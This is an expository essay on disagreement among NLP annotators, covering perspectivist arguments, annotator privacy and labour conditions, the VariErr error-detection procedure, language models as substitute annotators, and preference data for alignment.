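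The survey also defends merging labels when a team wants annotators to apply one fixed policy, such as a platform's rules, because the annotators' own opinions are then irrelevant. This is a fair reason not to use soft evaluation in such cases. It is a weaker reason to withhold individual labels, since disagreement among people applying the same rules can show where the rules are unclear.

Researchers who need information about annotators' backgrounds still rely on a few older datasets. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses one from 2020 and one from 2021. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarisation among annotators, uses the same 2021 dataset and three others from 2022 and 2023.

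### Privacy and cost

Those older datasets also show why teams hesitate. The two datasets in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* give each annotator's education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality. One adds income and the importance of religion, and the other adds whether the person is a parent. With five categories each for education, ideology, age and race, and three each for gender and sexuality, there are 5,625 possible combinations. In a pool of a thousand people, many would have a combination that nobody else shared. An identifier links that profile to every judgement the person made, perhaps on hundreds of political or hateful posts, so somebody who recognised the profile would learn a good deal about the person's views.

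Describing annotators is riskier still when there are only a few of them. CrossRE's data statement gives the age range, gender, ethnicity, native language, education and profession of two people, and anyone who knew the laboratory could probably identify them. That would do little harm, because their labels concern relations such as who founded a company, but it could be more harmful if the labels were about abortion or immigration. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a dataset about the causes of emotions, adds no demographic attributes to its files, to reduce data-protection risks. Members of the author team did the annotation, so such details could have identified people named on the paper.

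Plank answers this objection by asking teams to release backgrounds "responsibly", as do Prabhakaran and colleagues, but neither paper explains how to decide what is responsible. Kunilovskaya and colleagues are a little more specific, as they want studies of subjective language to report annotators' backgrounds but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data where it is unnecessary or unsafe. Teams that withhold backgrounds could still release each annotator's labels under an identifier. This would let others model each annotator and compare annotators, at much less risk than releasing full profiles.

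Cost is mainly an objection to collecting more labels, since a team that has already paid five people to label each text can publish their answers at almost no extra expense. At CrossRE's rates, having five people label the whole dataset would have cost about $95,000 instead of $19,000. Bassignana and Plank say they relied on one annotator because of time and money, and would have liked larger subsets labeled by several people.

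### How much demographics explain

The risk to privacy is harder to accept because annotators' backgrounds do not reliably explain their disagreement. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) support the move away from single gold labels but find that perspectivists often assume too much about demographics. They cite a study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not effectively predict disagreement about hate speech. Biester and colleagues found no significant gender differences across several tasks. Fleisig's earlier work found that race mattered for hate speech, but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem greatly helped predict their labels.

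The 2025 LeWiDi competition is further evidence that annotator identifiers are more useful than demographic profiles for predicting how a person will label. Its winning team gained a lot from annotators' earlier labels and almost nothing from their demographics.

Annotators' backgrounds are useful for more than prediction. Fleisig and colleagues argue that it matters whether people from different groups had a say, even if they often agree. Without demographic information, a reader can't tell whether the annotators of a hate speech dataset included anyone from the groups under attack, though aggregate statistics are enough to show this. Fleisig and colleagues advise teams that want to explain disagreement to ask annotators about whatever is likely to divide them on the task. They also want teams to document how many items each person labelled, which annotators they excluded and why they discarded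 any data, and to provide individual labels when possible.

Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting more data from minorities can burden the people it is supposed to represent, especially if the resulting systems don't serve them any better.

### Annotation as labour

Valette's criticism that publishing labels leaves working conditions unchanged also applies to Plank's requests. He compares annotation to a production line, where a project manager designs the task, a curator trains and checks the annotators, and the annotators work through samples without seeing the whole. He adds that if researchers care about an annotator's sincere perception, they should also ask whether the person was tired, hungry or worried, which may matter as much as origin or culture. On this view, the request for "as much metadata as possible" has no obvious limit. Completion times are a partial answer, because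 they can reveal some haste or fatigue without questions about anyone's private life.

A more serious problem is that annotators may not give their own opinion at all. Denton and colleagues report that crowdworkers in the United States fall outside minimum wage law and spend 18 unpaid minutes, partly searching for tasks, for every paid hour. In one survey they cite, 94% had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Such workers tend to guess what the client wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes the same behaviour among insecure workers, who comply rather than answer honestly to avoid losing money. It also finds that annotators increasingly check labels suggested by a model, and that people tend to confirm plausible suggestions. In either case, the individual labels would overstate agreement, and releasing them could not recover the opinions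 that annotators did not express.

Better conditions for annotators would remedy this, and Denton and colleagues recommend fair pay, clear instructions and a way to give feedback. Documentation can help readers judge the labels if it covers annotators' pay and any suggestions they received from a model, neither of which Plank mentions.

Valette would go further and replace much of this work with carefully built collections of texts, slower and more skilled annotation, and texts that already carry a label, such as reviews with ratings. These proposals would lead to better jobs. But a rating records what the reviewer thought of the product, not how different readers understand the review, so it can't replace several people's labels where readers' reactions are the subject.

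### Whose labels to use

In her ethics statement, Plank warns that "amplifying the voice of some might harm others". Individual labels make such harm easier. For example, a company could train a moderation system only on annotators who found comment A harmless, ignoring every member of the minority. But Plank also sees a chance to include under-represented groups, whom a majority vote would leave out.

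Fleisig and colleagues think dataset creators should state whose views they want to capture and how much disagreement they will accept. For a painting of a bird, for instance, "painting" and "bird" may both be reasonable labels, but "cat" is not. They point out that using a majority vote is also a choice about whose views count, since it gives every annotator equal weight regardless of how much they know about the subject. A team that publishes only the majority label makes that choice for everyone who uses the dataset, whereas publishing the individual labels lets users see the choice and make a different one.

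## Telling plausible variation from annotation error

A dataset that includes every annotator's label also includes their mistakes. An annotator may misread a sentence, misunderstand the guidelines or click the wrong button, and a model that learns from all the labels will learn these errors too. A majority vote would have overruled an error made by only one annotator. Plank excludes errors from human label variation, but her definition doesn't include a way to identify them. She has worked on that problem since 2014.

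### Hard cases in part-of-speech tagging

In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) studied how people label words by part of speech. Annotators with linguistics degrees tagged news, transcribed speech and tweets, using 12 categories and no guidelines for hard cases. Two people tagged each of 500 sentences or tweets per domain. The disagreements were much the same across domains, such as whether "social" in "social media" is an adjective or a noun. The rank correlation between the confusions in different domains ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. Crowdworkers confused many of the same categories.

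A regular pattern doesn't rule out shared misunderstandings, so the researchers also looked for errors directly. They searched news text for identical phrases in which the same word had different tags, and asked three linguists with PhDs whether each tag was plausible in its context. About 20% of the conflicting tags, or less than 2% of all tags, turned out to be errors. Nine linguistics faculty members then picked their preferred analyses of ten disputed examples, and disagreed on eight.

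A simple classifier separated errors from hard cases only moderately well, with an F1 of about 70% for errors. Because errors were rare, Plank and her co-authors concluded that learning to detect them "is often not worthwhile". This was reasonable for part-of-speech tags, which linguists rarely get wrong. But the search could only find inconsistent tags, so it would have missed any mistake that annotators made consistently.

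### The 2024 keynote

Ten years later, Plank devoted two of the four case studies in her NLPerspectives keynote to errors. Her slides, *From Human Label Variation and Model Uncertainty to Error Detection (and Back)?* (2024), show mistakes in well-known datasets of film reviews and named entities. In them, she also cites evidence that smaller amounts of better data can reduce the need for larger models. The workshop's audience already wanted to keep differing labels, but researchers who hope to learn from fewer and better examples also need to know which labels to keep. Plank told the audience that the field lacked "both a theory and operationalizable procedures" for separating error from plausible variation.

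One of the two case studies was a 2023 method by Leon Weber and Plank that improves automatic error detection by involving a person. The other was VariErr, a new dataset and a procedure for making similar ones.

### How VariErr works

The keynote illustrated the procedure with an NLI item in which someone steps across a threshold and "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head." Annotators judged whether this entails that "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down". In ChaosNLI, 72 of 100 crowdworkers chose entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction. The neutral votes make sense if "his" might refer to another man. The contradiction votes could be mistakes or reflect an unusual reading, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

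Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, a paper Plank co-wrote, therefore collected reasons as well as labels:

1. **Label and explain.** Four annotators, all Master's students in computational linguistics except for the paper's first author, gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label. For Tommy, the reason for entailment was that the picture hit his head. The reason for neutral was that he might have hurt someone else, and the reason for contradiction was that he felt a strong emotion but no injury.
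2. **Wait.** At least a month passed before the second round.
3. **Judge.** The same four people saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, including their own, without names. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether each explanation made sense for its label.
4. **Identify errors.** A pair counts as self-validated if its author answers "yes", and as peer-validated if at least two of the other three do. A label is an error if none of its explanations is self-validated.

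The annotator who wrote the explanation for contradiction rejected it in the second round, so contradiction is an error for this item. Entailment and neutral both remain valid. When several annotators have chosen a label, it remains valid as long as at least one of them still accepts their own explanation.

The published results for all 500 items match the keynote's counts of label-explanation pairs. Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

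| | Label-explanation pairs | Different labels, summed over items | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated | 1,712 (88.6%) | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated | 1,601 (82.8%) | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Annotators rejected some of their own labels but still supported an average of 1.5 per item, so errors account for only part of the disagreement.

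The paper and the keynote also report self-identified errors in 188 items, or 37.6%. This figure seems to use a looser definition of error. Self-validation eliminated 129 of the 878 labels, so at most 129 items (26%) can contain an erroneous label under the paper's rule. The 188 are probably the items where at least one annotator did not validate their own explanation. Neither percentage is a typical error rate for NLI, because VariErr's items come from ChaosNLI and are all hard cases.

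### Detecting errors automatically

Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. To see whether software could replace the second round, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. They scored the rankings by average precision:

AP = (1/E) Σ (errors among the first r labels / r)

Here E is the number of errors, and the sum covers each rank r that holds an error. If a method ranks a list's only two errors first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%.

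| Method | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 |
| Votes of ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 |
| Votes of VariErr's four annotators | 40.8 |
| Peer judgements | 46.5 |
| VariErr votes, with Datamaps breaking ties | 50.4 |

Datamaps tracks how much probability a small model gives each label during training, and treats low probability as a sign of error. The GPT models had the annotators' explanations as input, while Datamaps used only the labels. These results are from early 2024, when GPT-4 was a leading model, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

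Vote counts do well partly because of how VariErr defines an error. A label with one supporter becomes an error if that person changes their mind, while a label with four supporters becomes an error only if all four do. If annotators failed to validate each explanation independently at the average rate of 11.4%, a label with one supporter would be an error 11.4% of the time, and a label with two supporters only 1.3% of the time. This should worry perspectivists, because the labels most easily counted as errors are those of lone dissenters.

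### Changed minds and lasting mistakes

An annotator's change of mind isn't always a correction. In one VariErr item, the text states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives a price in cents, but rejected this explanation in the second round, so the label counts as an error. It would have passed peer validation, because two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense.

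Annotators also become less consistent as the time between rounds grows. In a study of matching words across languages, cited in *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023), consistency fell steadily as the gap increased from a week to a month. VariErr's gap of a month or more made it harder for annotators to repeat their answers from memory, but it also gave their judgements time to change. They also saw everyone else's explanations. An annotator who rejected their own label may have noticed a slip, accepted a colleague's argument or simply felt differently that day. A comparison group whose members reviewed only their own explanations would help separate these causes.

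Abercrombie and his co-authors propose measuring agreement within annotators as well as between them, and interpreting the two together:

| | Annotators consistent over time | Annotators inconsistent over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Agree with each other** | Straightforward task | Systematic errors or changing values |
| **Disagree with each other** | Differing perspectives | Ambiguous or difficult task, or poor-quality labels |

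Few researchers collect the data this requires. A search of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive found only 56 that reported how consistent individual annotators were. The scheme also puts ambiguity and carelessness in the same cell, so inconsistency alone can't identify an error. It classes both ambiguity and error as undesirable sources of disagreement, whereas Plank counts ambiguity as plausible variation. On subjective tasks, annotators may also change a label because their reaction has changed. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) note in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* that hate speech labels depend on emotional and moral responses.

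VariErr's results depend heavily on which four people took part, and four other annotators might have produced a very different number of errors. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates the annotator's influence from the item's. How often people rejected their own labels varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items (standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.05 in log-odds). On these estimates, an average annotator would reject about 7% of their own labels, compared with 21% for someone one standard deviation more self-critical and 2% for someone one standard deviation less so.

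Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, even though those labels differed from the consensus more often. Chew and colleagues conclude that a model in which each annotator has their own truth fits VariErr better than a model with one shared truth. This supports Plank's view that much NLI disagreement is plausible, although an annotator's habit of doubting their own work does not count as a perspective. Chew and colleagues also caution that these influences are hard to separate with few annotators, and that people may agree because they use the same shortcut.

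Other evidence also suggests that the disagreement has a pattern. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that VariErr annotators who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), one annotator used "neutral" most and "entailment" least, while another used "contradiction" most. A lasting misunderstanding of the guidelines could also produce such habits.

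Self-validation is least able to catch lasting misunderstandings. Annotators rejected 153 explanations for "neutral", and in 92 of these cases the author stood by the explanation while the peers did not. Some of these authors were probably wrong, but others may have had a legitimate minority reading, and letting the peers decide would bring back the majority vote.

More annotators would help distinguish a recurring minority view from one person's slip. Pachinger and colleagues, in a paper at *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2025), relabelled 1,983 online comments for toxicity. They concluded from a manual analysis that five labels per comment allow finer distinctions between real disagreement and error.

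### Language models as substitutes for annotators

Plank's group has also studied whether language models could do some of this work. In a 2025 study by Beiduo Chen, Plank and others, people chose the labels and a model wrote the explanations. The model's explanations were about as useful as human ones for estimating how 100 crowdworkers would divide among the labels. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) builds on that study.

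Zuo and colleagues used language models for both VariErr rounds. Four openly available models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote explanations for every label they could justify and then scored those explanations. Three of the models justified all three labels for every item, so the scoring step had many labels to remove. The best set-up reached an average precision of 26.8% at finding the annotators' self-identified errors. GPT-4 reached 31.3%, but it judged the annotators' own explanations.

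In a second test, Zuo and colleagues trained two small models on different versions of the labels and measured how well the models predicted the ChaosNLI distributions for 550 other items. They scored the predictions by KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so lower is better.

| Labels used to train BERT | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All first-round human labels | 0.170 |
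| Human labels without self-identified errors | 0.251 |
| Model-generated labels before validation (three of the four models) | 0.118 |
| Best model-generated labels after validation | 0.072 |

Removing the errors that people had found in their own annotations made the predictions worse. This is weak evidence against human validation, because the measure favours predictions that spread probability across the labels. The unvalidated labels in the third row gave entailment, neutral and contradiction equal shares on every item, so they didn't distinguish between items, yet they scored better than the human labels. The crowdworkers' distributions also contain mistakes that nobody has removed, so a cleaner training set could be further from them. When the language models removed suspected errors from the human labels, F1 improved in every comparison, but KL divergence improved in only one of 24.

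The method can't yet replace annotators. Zuo and colleagues chose the cut-off for a valid explanation partly by comparing the results with human labels for the same items, which a team starting a new dataset wouldn't have. They also warn that the models may introduce social and cultural biases and marginalise minority views. Language models could reasonably flag doubtful labels for a person to check, but researchers can't tell from a model's output alone whether people would disagree.

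### Human values and alignment

The same problem arises in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Developers train language models partly on preference datasets, in which annotators choose the better of two answers. In 2022 Plank wrote that human labels "provide human interpretations and values", and a closing slide in her 2024 keynote lists alignment among several topics related to label variation. She discusses alignment at greatest length in a short position paper, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), which argues that preserving human label variation should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German).

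Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single merged label. They cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others that found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in two such datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases to pure error. In one example, two annotators disagreed over whether a list of blue cocktails should start with the recipes or with a friendly introduction.

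The paper recommends recruiting annotators who reflect the population a model will serve, releasing each person's preferences, and collecting ratings as well as pairwise choices. When a system must reach a single decision, it could record dissenting views, as courts do.

These are sensible proposals, but the case for treating variation as an end in itself is weaker for some kinds than for others. Disagreement about a political answer may well reflect people's values, whereas disagreement about whose head Tommy hit comes from an ambiguous pronoun. Mistakes reflect no values, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that reliably separating them from human label variation "remains challenging".
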